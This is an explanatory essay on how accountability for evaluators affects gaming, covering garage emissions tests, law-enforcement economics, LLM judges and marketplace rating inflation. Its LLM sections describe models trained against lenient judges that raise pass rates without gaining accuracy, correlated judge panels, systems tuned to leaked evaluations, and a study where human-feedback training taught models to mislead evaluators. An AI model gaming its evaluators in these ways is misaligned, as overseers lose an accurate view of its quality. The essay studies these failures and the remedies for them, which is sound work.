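# How accountability for evaluators affects the gaming of automated evaluation

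## Evaluators, gaming and three kinds of cost

An evaluator issues verdicts on quality, safety or correctness. It may be a person, a firm, a language model or a system that adds up votes. A principal relies on these verdicts and wants them to be accurate. The evaluated party, which may be a person, a firm or a model, gains from a favourable verdict whether or not its work deserves one, and the evaluator may have its own reasons to give one. Economists have long studied this arrangement in policing, auditing and regulation. It now matters in computing too, because developers use language models to grade the output of other language models.

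New York State, for example, licenses private garages to test car emissions, so the state is the principal, the garage is the evaluator and the car owner is the evaluated party. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. An owner whose car pollutes too much can pay for a repair. Or a mechanic can disconnect the battery, which wipes the fault codes that the test reads, and the car may then pass while polluting as much as before. This is gaming, which means raising a score without raising the quality it should measure. Some garages go further and test a clean car in place of the dirty one.

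A false pass is a favourable verdict on something bad, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad items that pass. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of cars that should fail. A false alarm is the opposite error, an unfavourable verdict on something good.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or approves outputs, often those of other models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user gives the model one or more items, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and asks it to score one item, choose between two or rank several. The model returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Developers use these verdicts to measure performance, label data and train other models. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that developers have adopted LLM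 judges without enough evidence that the verdicts measure what they should.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a false pass of this kind. A piece of code contained live production credentials in plain text, and its error handling silently discarded every error. The judge scored it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Leniency towards tidy-looking code shifts scores in a consistent direction, so a system that trains against the judge can learn to exploit it, whereas random mistakes would mostly add noise to the scores.

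### Three costs that go by one name

Accountability here means that someone checks an evaluator's verdicts and the evaluator faces consequences based on the result. In ordinary speech, the word covers three costs to the evaluator: for being wrong, for giving an unwelcome verdict, and for breaking procedure. Only the cost for being wrong depends on ground truth, meaning the correct answer as someone has established it independently of the evaluator.

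The usual way to penalise evaluators for being wrong is a back-check, in which someone independently repeats some of their evaluations. Britain does this for the MOT, its annual roadworthiness test. According to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*, government examiners retested 1,487 randomly chosen cars in 2023–24 and disagreed with the garage in 13.7% of cases. False passes made up 10.7% and false alarms 3.0%. These two figures add up to the overall rate of disagreement, so both must be shares of the whole sample, although the magazine treats the 10.7% as a share of the cars that passed. Neither figure is therefore the false-pass rate, which is the share of unroadworthy cars that garages passed. If 30% of the sample was unroadworthy, for example, that rate would be about 36%.

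The consequences were mild. The agency began disciplinary action against 14 garages, sent warning letters to 67 others and took no action in 123 cases that its examiners considered marginal. About one in fifteen of the errors that the examiners found led to disciplinary action.

A cost for an unwelcome verdict, by contrast, applies whether or not the verdict is correct. In New York, owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The state fixed the test fee at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairs on a single popular car could bring in more than $2,200 a year. A garage risked losing that business even when it was right to fail a customer's car. Bennett and colleagues found higher pass rates where garages had more rivals within 0.2 miles. Garages that test only their own organisation's fleet, and so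 have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were close by. Customer pressure is therefore a better explanation than, for instance, tricks spreading between neighbouring mechanics.

Checking whether an evaluator followed the procedure is easier than checking whether the verdict was true. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency oversees the MOT, and its *How we're tackling MOT fraud* describes how it pursues "ghost" tests, in which a tester issues a pass certificate for a car he has never seen. Investigators compare test records with number-plate cameras to find out whether the car was anywhere near the garage. Successful prosecutions for MOT malpractice rose from 18 in 2022–23 to 32 in 2024–25, and the agency stops about 300 garages a year from testing. One tester who issued ten fraudulent certificates received a community order with 200 hours of unpaid work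 and had to pay £2,000 in costs.

A ghost certificate breaks procedure even if the car is in perfect order, and a tester who follows every step can still misjudge a brake. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) discusses the same choice between punishing a dangerous act and punishing the harm that follows. Its example is a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill. A $10 million fine after a spill and a $1 million fine for using the tank deter equally well, but more owners can afford the smaller one. However, rules about conduct work only when an inspector can verify the conduct. A regulator can see whether a factory has installed a filter, but may have no way to tell how carefully the staff clean it. An evaluator who faces procedural penalties likewise has a reason to complete the checklist and do no more.

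### When honesty pays

Suppose that an evaluator gains b from a false pass. The gain might be a bribe, a returning customer or the hour saved by not looking closely. The principal back-checks a fraction q of verdicts and fines the evaluator P for each false pass that it finds. The false pass brings in b and costs qP on average, so honesty pays when

qP > b.

If b = 10 and q = 0.2, P must exceed 50. An experiment in Gujarat also used a check rate of 0.2 for pollution auditors.

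This is the standard condition in the economics of law enforcement, where a person breaks the law only if the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times the fine. Only the product matters, so a principal can save money by checking less and fining more, until the fine reaches everything the evaluator owns. An evaluator that stands to gain 10 and can lose at most 40 will stay honest only if the principal checks more than a quarter of its verdicts. The MOT survey's 1,487 retests cover roughly one in 20,000 of the more than 32 million vehicles that garages test each year. If these retests were the only deterrent, the fine would have to be more than 20,000 times a garage's gain to keep it honest. Any deterrence in the British system must therefore come mostly from targeted investigations.

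The back-check can also be wrong. Suppose it misses a tenth of false passes and wrongly condemns a tenth of honest verdicts. An honest evaluator can then be fined too, so dishonesty adds only 0.8qP to the evaluator's expected fines, and the fine in the example has to rise from 50 to 62.5.

### Where a doubtful evaluator draws the line

An evaluator often has no temptation to lie and simply does not know whether an item is good. Let p be the chance, in its estimation, that the item is bad. The principal fines it P1 for a false pass and P2 for a false alarm, and checks passes and fails equally often, so that the check rate drops out of the comparison. Passing the item costs pP1 on average, and failing it costs (1 − p)P2. The evaluator does better to pass the item only if

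p < P2/(P1 + P2).

With a fine of 9 for a false pass and 1 for a false alarm, the evaluator does best to fail any item with more than a 10% chance of being bad, so an item that is 85% likely to be good fails. The principal may want this if a false pass does nine times as much damage as a false alarm. Multiplying both fines by ten doesn't change the threshold, but it gives the evaluator more reason to work at finding out the truth.

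A one-sided penalty applies to false passes but not to false alarms, or the reverse. If P2 is zero, the threshold is zero, and the evaluator can avoid every fine by failing any item it has the slightest doubt about. If P1 is zero, it can pass everything without being fined. A principal may create this problem by accident, for instance by re-examining only the items that passed.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, analyze rewards for police officers who report violations. An officer who takes a bribe gives up the reward for reporting the violation, so higher rewards reduce bribery. But they also make it more profitable to frame innocent people. The best reward balances these two harms and can be quite low. Polinsky and Shavell also mention that the economists Becker and Stigler had earlier considered requiring enforcers to post a bond. A bond is a form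 of stake, which is money or standing that an evaluator forfeits if someone later rules its verdict wrong.

The cost of an unwelcome verdict enters the same calculation. Suppose failing an item costs the evaluator an extra c, whether or not the verdict is right. With a fine of 90 for passing a bad item, a fine of 10 for failing a good one, and a check rate of 0.2, passing an item that is bad with probability p costs 18p on average, and failing it costs 2(1 − p) + c. The threshold is again 10% when c is zero. It doubles to 20% when c is 2 and rises to 60% when c is 10, so the evaluator then passes some items that are more likely bad than good. Once c exceeds 18, it passes even items it knows to be bad. A principal who sets the fines carefully but ignores what customers do to an honest evaluator can therefore end up with a threshold far from the intended one.

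### When quality beats gaming

The evaluated party also has a choice to make. Let V be the value of a pass, k the cost of real quality and g the cost of gaming. Good work passes at rate t and gamed work at rate f. Investing in quality yields tV − k on average, and gaming yields fV − g. Quality is the better choice when

(t − f)V > k − g.

Take V = 100, k = 30 and g = 5, so quality costs 25 more than gaming. The table shows how four evaluators would affect the choice between the two.

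| Evaluator | t | f | (t − f)V | k − g | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately accurate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 40 | 25 | Quality |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 | 25 | Gaming |
| Harsh | 0.50 | 0.30 | 20 | 25 | Gaming |
| More accurate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 70 | 25 | Quality |

The harsh evaluator passes only 30% of gamed work, compared with 50% for the moderately accurate one, but it also fails half of all good work, so investing in quality is no longer worthwhile. A principal who tracked only the pass rate for gamed work would see the harsh evaluator as an improvement. Penalizing evaluators for false passes but not for false failures can make them this harsh.

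The same algebra applies to legal deterrence. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell show that mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions both weaken deterrence, multiplying it by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals t − f. In their earlier paper, they calculate the effect of deliberate errors. An 11% chance of a $10,000 fine deters everyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. If officers settle for bribes of 70% of the fine, and can also extort money from innocent people 30% as often as they catch offenders, the same enforcement deters only those who would gain less than $539.

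Higher stakes favour quality in this formula, as long as good work passes more often than gamed work. The common worry that high stakes breed gaming is still reasonable, because f and g do not stay fixed. When a pass is worth more, evaluated parties have more reason to search for tricks, and the tricks they find raise f or lower g. Parties also differ in how well they game. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) models each party as having a natural level of performance and a separate gaming ability, so a high score may reflect either.

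An evaluator can sometimes make gaming less attractive by changing what it measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating earns more than study. If both count equally, study earns more, because it adds 4 points and each trick adds only 3. But if each trick adds 5 points an hour, a student who splits an hour between them gains 2.5 points on both the test and the homework, which is more than study adds to either, so no weighting of the two marks can make study the best use of time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a grading rule can bring about the desired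 effort exactly when the student cannot redirect that effort into something else that scores better.

Evaluators do not measure some aspects of quality at all. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) shows that an AI system which optimises against an evaluator will put too little effort into whatever the evaluator does not cover. Suppose two aspects of a task are equally valuable but only one affects the score, and the score halves the weight the system gives to the other. If the returns to effort diminish as a square root, the system divides its effort 80 to 20 when an even split would be best. The result assumes that scores pull behaviour at least partly away from the principal's goals, which is hard to dispute for a system trained on scores. It also limits what accountability can do, because a back-check that measures the same things as the evaluator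 can make the verdicts on those things more accurate but does not change the incentive to neglect everything else.

### How a cost can reach a language model

The formulas assume an evaluator that can lose something, but a language model has no income, customers or licence to lose. A full incentive requires a party that bears the loss, can foresee it, and can act differently to avoid it. An LLM judge can be held accountable through training, through replacement or reweighting, and through the people who deploy it, and these routes meet the three conditions to different degrees.

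In training, a developer compares the judge's verdicts with ground truth and adjusts the model to make its errors rarer. The fines P1 and P2 become weights on the two kinds of error. If the developer weights false passes nine times as heavily as false alarms, and the model estimates probabilities well, the judge behaves as if it had a 10% threshold. Wang and Huang defend this way of describing trained systems. They think it is enough that some objective would account for the observed behaviour, whatever goes on inside the model. That is a fair defence of using the formulas to predict what a model will do, but it does not give the model a stake in its verdicts. A garage owner who hears that inspections will double next month can recalculate tonight, whereas a wrong verdict in use changes nothing for a trained judge with fixed parameters unless the developer trains it again. Training therefore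 supplies an incentive only in this "as if" sense. *Context Over Content* (2026) documents that judges do react to talk of consequences in their instructions, but there the consequences fall on the model under evaluation, not on the judge.

Developers routinely compare a judge's verdicts with human ones to decide whether it is good enough to stand in for people or needs more work, a practice that *Metric Match* (2026) describes. Replacement is a form of selection in which judges that do badly are dropped. This gives the model itself no incentive, but it does give one to a company that sells the judge and would lose the contract.

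Reweighting keeps the judge and corrects for its errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate of how good a system is. In a simple version, if a judge passes good items at rate t, bad items at rate f, and a share s of all items, then the share of good items is (s − f)/(t − f). With t = 0.9, f = 0.5 and s = 0.7, half of the items are good. Reweighting protects the principal from a known bias, but it does not discourage gaming of individual verdicts, since each gamed item that passes still earns its V.

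The correction also goes out of date. Suppose the evaluated systems learn the judge's weaknesses and f climbs from 0.5 to 0.7. Half of the items are still good, but the judge now passes 80% of all items, and the old correction puts the good share at 75%. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, expects this kind of drift in search and question-answering systems because developers increasingly build judges into the systems that those same judges later grade. A judge's agreement with human assessors on last year's systems is then weak evidence of its accuracy on this year's. Dietz proposes collecting fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle, in effect a permanent back-check.

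The people who deploy a judge can face incentives in the full sense, because they have revenue and reputations to lose, can foresee a penalty, and decide which model to use, what to tell it and how often to check it. Lawmakers can make them liable for errors, as they did with credit rating agencies. The difficulty is identifying who should be held responsible. Failure-First, a small AI safety project, warns of an accountability gap when no identifiable agent answers for an evaluator's failures, and its own experience illustrates the risk. An audit of 20 items found that its LLM grader had been right on only 15% of them, and the bad grades had already affected the claims in a research paper and the project's own decisions. Twenty items are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to show that the grader was unfit for use.

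When a person or firm is accountable for the judge, the checking formula applies to them as it does to a garage. If a company saves 10 by skipping validation, and there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider will test its judge and find the errors, it has a financial reason to validate only if exposure would cost it more than 50.

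## An LLM judge that nobody checks

A company that doesn't validate its LLM judge may never learn how wrong the judge is, especially if it also trains its models on the judge's verdicts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this kind of error. A language model learned to satisfy a judge that had no answer key, while a check hidden from both the model and the judge recorded how often the answers were right.

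The questions came from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems with single-number answers. The main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. As the judge, it then scored each answer separately from 0 to 1, based on the question, the answer and its working. A score of 0.5 or more was a pass. Zhou paired passing and failing answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the passing ones. This kind of loop is called self-play.

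After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using a hidden check that compared each final number with the known answer. The check never appeared in a prompt and did not influence training, so it was a back-check without consequences, unlike the back-checks that pollution auditors faced in Gujarat.

The judge passed 71.6% of the answers before self-play and 93.8% afterwards. The share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These figures are averages over three runs with similar results.

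The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained model judge the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, its false-pass rate rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers that passed also became shorter on average. They were cleanly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic, which is evidence against padding or a similar surface trick as the explanation.

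The training method did not cause the inflation either. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's scores did not inflate. Rewarding the judge's approval instead raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

The inflation doesn't require training. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, let the judge pick one, and used hidden unit tests to check whether it was correct. As the number of programs the judge could choose from rose from one to 16, its overestimate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A developer who generates many outputs and keeps the one the judge rates highest can therefore get much the same inflation without intending to game the evaluation.

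### The judge-truth gap and its ceiling

The judge-truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, f the false-pass rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge fails. The judge passes a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them wrongly. Adding these two and subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before self-play, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.507, so the judge was already overstating accuracy by 51 points. Self-play added another 23 points, bringing the gap to 0.735. More than two-thirds of Zhou's headline figure comes from the judge's initial leniency, and the rest comes from optimising against the judge.

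The gap is largest when the judge passes every answer, right or wrong, so it cannot exceed 1 − a. This bound holds because no pass rate can exceed 100%, so no experiment could falsify it, though Zhou presents it as falsifiable. Zhou's experiments do show that self-play left accuracy almost unchanged and pushed the gap close to its maximum when accuracy was low (see the table of Zhou's results).

| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Ceiling | Gap after self-play | False-pass rate after self-play |
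|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

Zhou caused the low accuracy by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which produced many wrong answers that the judge could pass. When the model could reason step by step, the gap was only about 0.09, in a single run on a variant of the maths problems. On the factual questions, the gap was slightly negative because the judge failed more correct answers than it passed wrong ones.

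High accuracy protects the average score because it leaves few wrong answers for the judge to pass. Even in the step-by-step run, the judge still passed 54% of wrong answers after self-play. That error rate may be tolerable for a principal who wants a rough average, but not for one who acts on individual verdicts.

The effect on incentives is clearer from t − f, the difference between the pass rates of good and gamed work. In Zhou's main setting, it fell from 0.313 to 0.059 after self-play. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a pass is worth 100 and quality costs 25 more than gaming. Under the original judge, quality brought in about 31 more than gaming, which was enough to cover the extra cost. After self-play it brought in only about 6 more, so gaming became the better choice.

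The models in these experiments had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The result also does not appear every time. Zhou repeated the full loop five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and the other two showed no inflation. The effect was also weaker in a Llama model that judged its own work more strictly from the start.

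### Why more judges did not help

Using judges from other developers as a defence did not stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of them before self-play and 57% after. Gemma's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rose from 57% to 77%. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs.

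A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then passes half of all wrong answers, so a panel that requires three judges to agree would pass only 12.5% of them if the judges' errors were independent. But the judges tend to be fooled by the same plausible answers, so the panel passes about 36%. If the evaluated model learns to make all its wrong answers plausible, each judge's false-pass rate rises to 90% and the panel's doubles to 73%. Zhou proves that a different voting rule does not solve this, because making wrong answers more plausible to every judge cannot lower the panel's false-pass rate under any rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer.

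Zhou's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the correlation mattered. Before self-play, three independent judges with the same individual error rates would have unanimously passed 24% of wrong answers, while the actual panel passed 44%. After self-play, the figures were 47% and 55%. So correlation made the panel much weaker than independent judges at first, but by the end the larger problem was that every judge was being fooled more often. Training the model against the panel itself raised the panel's false-pass rate from 41% to 73%, and raised the rate for a fourth judge, which had no role in the training, from 56% to 85%.

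Correlated errors are common even when nobody is gaming. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

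The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Using models from different developers helped little, because they shared almost as many errors as models from the same developer. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

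Asking one judge several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% on a difficult set of comparisons. The correlation between its repeated errors was above 0.9.

Some developers save money by reviewing only the items on which judges disagree. This misses any error that all the judges make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) created false claims by changing a number or a name in a true statement. Panels of three small judges unanimously accepted claims with altered numbers 3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and claims with altered names 18 times as often. When the same judges were given a trustworthy reference text, they never unanimously accepted a false claim.

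### Making the judge answer first

Reference texts are often unavailable, so Zhou tried to improve the judge without them. When told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers on the 128-question subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and passed the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the model's answer throughout. The false-pass rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in this subset.

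Once a judge has committed to a number, it can pass a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If it reaches that number independently and solves a share s of the problems correctly, its false-pass rate is at most 1 − s. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, so it would have passed at most 7% of wrong answers if it had worked independently when judging. Instead, it passed 71.9% after being told to recompute, about ten times that limit. Either it didn't actually solve the problems when judging, or the answer it was shown influenced its solution.

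Other work also suggests that instructions are a weak remedy. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores influence a judge that can see them. In the one case where it tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning, neither reduced this influence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions, after which the judge's agreement with reference scores, most of them supplied by a model, levelled off. The only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

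Some of the improvement Zhou reports may come from giving the judge more room to reason. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that scored a visible answer could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Zhou does not separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of answering first.

The remedy also needs a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points, but it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The method requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. The maths experiment met both conditions. The model answered only a fifth of the questions correctly with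 its reasoning switched off, but as judge it could solve nearly all of them.

Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new judge prevented the inflation without making the model better at maths.

The judge faced no consequences for its errors in these experiments. Training rewarded answers for passing, but nothing rewarded the model for grading accurately. Zhou never tested a judge that faced consequences, so the experiments don't show whether their absence caused the false passes. Training judges on their accuracy would be one way to test this. The remedy that worked was to have the judge write its own answer first, which changed its procedure but not its incentives. This resembles the rules about conduct that regulators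 use when they can verify the conduct, since a program can easily confirm that the judge followed the procedure.

### Correcting a score that nobody has gamed

A judge with fixed error rates distorts benchmark scores even if no one has optimised against the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. A model that is right half the time then scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Scores overstate accuracy for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understate it for models above that. They also shrink the gaps between models, so a ten-point lead in true accuracy appears as a six-point lead.

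To correct the score, a developer has people label a sample of answers and uses those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. The formula from the previous section, (s − f)/(t − f), then gives the true accuracy as (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

The number of human labels limits how precise this estimate can be. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the sample, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 59% in this example, however many further answers the judge grades. That is too wide to distinguish two similar models. Lee and colleagues also examined seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. None was accurate enough to beat averaging the same number of human labels, though one judge did so on another benchmark.

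The correction still works if the share of good answers changes, but not once gaming has raised f. In Zhou's experiment, the formula with error rates from before self-play correctly converts the original pass rate of 71.6% into an accuracy of 21%. With the same error rates, it converts the later pass rate of 93.8% into an accuracy of 92%, when the true figure was 20%.

This failure also suggests a way to detect gaming. If the error rates are fixed and t is greater than f, the pass rate can rise only when accuracy does. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model's responses every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias cannot make the first judge's score rise while the second's falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models for the same purpose and counts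 a criterion as met only if all three agree. Neither paper treats its reference judges as ground truth. The findings on correlated errors support this caution, because the comparison misses anything that fools both sets of judges.

### How reliable judges are before anyone games them

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges for *Reliability without Validity*, the largest audit of 2026. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the judges agreed with human experts 79% to 85% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement.

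Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can explain only part of the difference. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and the kappa figure apparently includes them, which would explain much of the rest.

Norman and colleagues' other results do not depend on this. One small judge gave the same verdict almost every time it saw the same pair, yet it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected without bias. A developer who tested only for consistency would have rated this judge highly. Another judge ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. The best judges did well on JudgeBench, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88. The researchers switched off the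 models' built-in reasoning, so current judges may do better in normal use.

Replacing a judge with a newer or larger one is not a reliable fix. Yang and colleagues tested six such upgrades, each from one model to the next in its series, on three sets of comparisons. Only two of the 18 tests showed a clear improvement, and both were for the upgrade from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up. Better judges were less biased, but even the newest MiniMax model in the study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

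Claims that LLM judges now outperform people also need care. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that studies often compare a judge with a pooled human label, which can make the judge look better than people when the raters disagree with each other. In a matched comparison, human raters did better than the judges on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

### Judges that developers can build into their systems

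These audits measure judges on answers that nobody had tailored to them. Such answers will become rare if developers keep building judges into their own systems, as Dietz expects. If a judge is good enough to grade systems, developers can also use it to improve them, by reordering search results or filtering training data. The systems then drift towards whatever the judge scores highly.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, simulated this drift. They took the entries to a search competition, reordered each system's results with an LLM judge called Umbrela, and graded them with the same judge. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human judgment put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Agreement between the judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking fell to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the same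 order.

Yet people also judged the reordered results to be better. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to build the judge into their systems, and a rule against doing so would lower quality. But the judge's score rises by more than the quality does, and nobody can tell how much more without asking people to judge the results again.

Keeping the details of an evaluation secret helps for a while. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) modified a question-answering system to suit an LLM judge and got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation had leaked or were predictable. They recommend blind evaluation and a variety of methods. Dietz is more pessimistic in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a short summary of the argument for a wider audience, arguing that developers can train against a panel as easily as against a single judge and can build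 anything else used in an evaluator into a system. Zhou's experiment with the three-judge panel supports this.

But Zhou's other results suggest an exception to Dietz's argument. If a judge solves the problem before grading, a system that incorporates the judge gains little unless its answers are also correct, so optimising against that judge is close to optimising for correctness. Incorporating an evaluator does harm to the extent that its approval differs from real quality. With maths problems, a developer can nearly eliminate that difference. Dietz's argument is strongest for judging whether a document is relevant to someone's question, because relevance has no such exact check.

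Dietz's remedy of fresh human judgments rests on the idea that developers cannot build human judgment into a system. But they can train a model to imitate it or to please the people who supply it. Zhou cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead their human evaluators.

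## Marketplace customers and leaderboard voters

Fresh human judgments also have weaknesses, some of which depend on the consequences for the person judging. A customer who leaves a harsh rating on an online marketplace may have to deal with an angry seller, or may feel guilty about damaging someone's livelihood. Marketplace ratings tend to rise over the years. Visitors who vote on an anonymous AI leaderboard have neither worry, and their votes don't drift upwards in this way, but a careless or dishonest vote has no worse consequences for them than a careful one.

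### Ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied about ten years of ratings from a large online labour market. Employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, and rate them from one to five stars when the contract ends. The employer is the evaluator, the worker is the evaluated party, and the principals are the future employers who rely on the rating. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data, including one for home rentals and one for local services.

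Higher ratings could mean better work, since the platform might have improved its search tools or bad workers might have left. There is no ground truth for the quality of the work, so Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of employer satisfaction that was under less upward pressure. If star ratings rise faster than the second measure, the difference is an estimate of how far standards have fallen.

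The platform had created one such measure by asking employers for a private assessment as well as the public one, promising that neither the worker nor other employers would see it. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% of public ratings were three stars or lower. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody publicly criticised a worker they had praised privately, so nearly all the errors in the public ratings were false passes.

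From June 2014 the private question used a scale from 0 to 10, which made it possible to compare trends. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score rose for the same employers and contracts, so employers were rating more generously in public even as they became less satisfied.

Nine months is too short to explain a ten-year rise, so the researchers turned to the written reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. If employers had kept their standards, the predicted and actual stars should have risen together. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. Filippas and colleagues attribute the 0.61-star gap, 67.7% of the total 0.90-star rise, to lower standards. Ratings also rose among reviews that used identical phrases.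 Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The estimate varies across versions of the study. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), the earliest, attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards. The 2019 version put the share above 50%. The abstract of the article published in 2022 attributes "much of the observed increase" to lower standards without giving a number.

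Filippas and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, because written praise can inflate too. But the estimate could also be too high. Written reviews are an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so a model that predicts from them tends to stay too close to the average it learned from. If its predictions captured only 60% of any real change, the predicted rise of 0.29 stars would correspond to a real improvement of about 0.48, and lower standards would account for 46% of the increase in ratings instead of 68%. The researchers got similar results with other training periods and other algorithms, but most such algorithms share this tendency. The conclusion that lower standards explain a large part of the increase is therefore safer than any of the exact shares.

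### Why the drift goes upwards

The researchers explain the drift with a model of an employer who has just received bad work. Telling the truth gives the employer some satisfaction, worth h. A bad rating also costs the worker L in future pay, and the employer feels a share r of that loss, through guilt, complaints or a worker who refuses to cooperate again. The employer is honest only if

h > rL.

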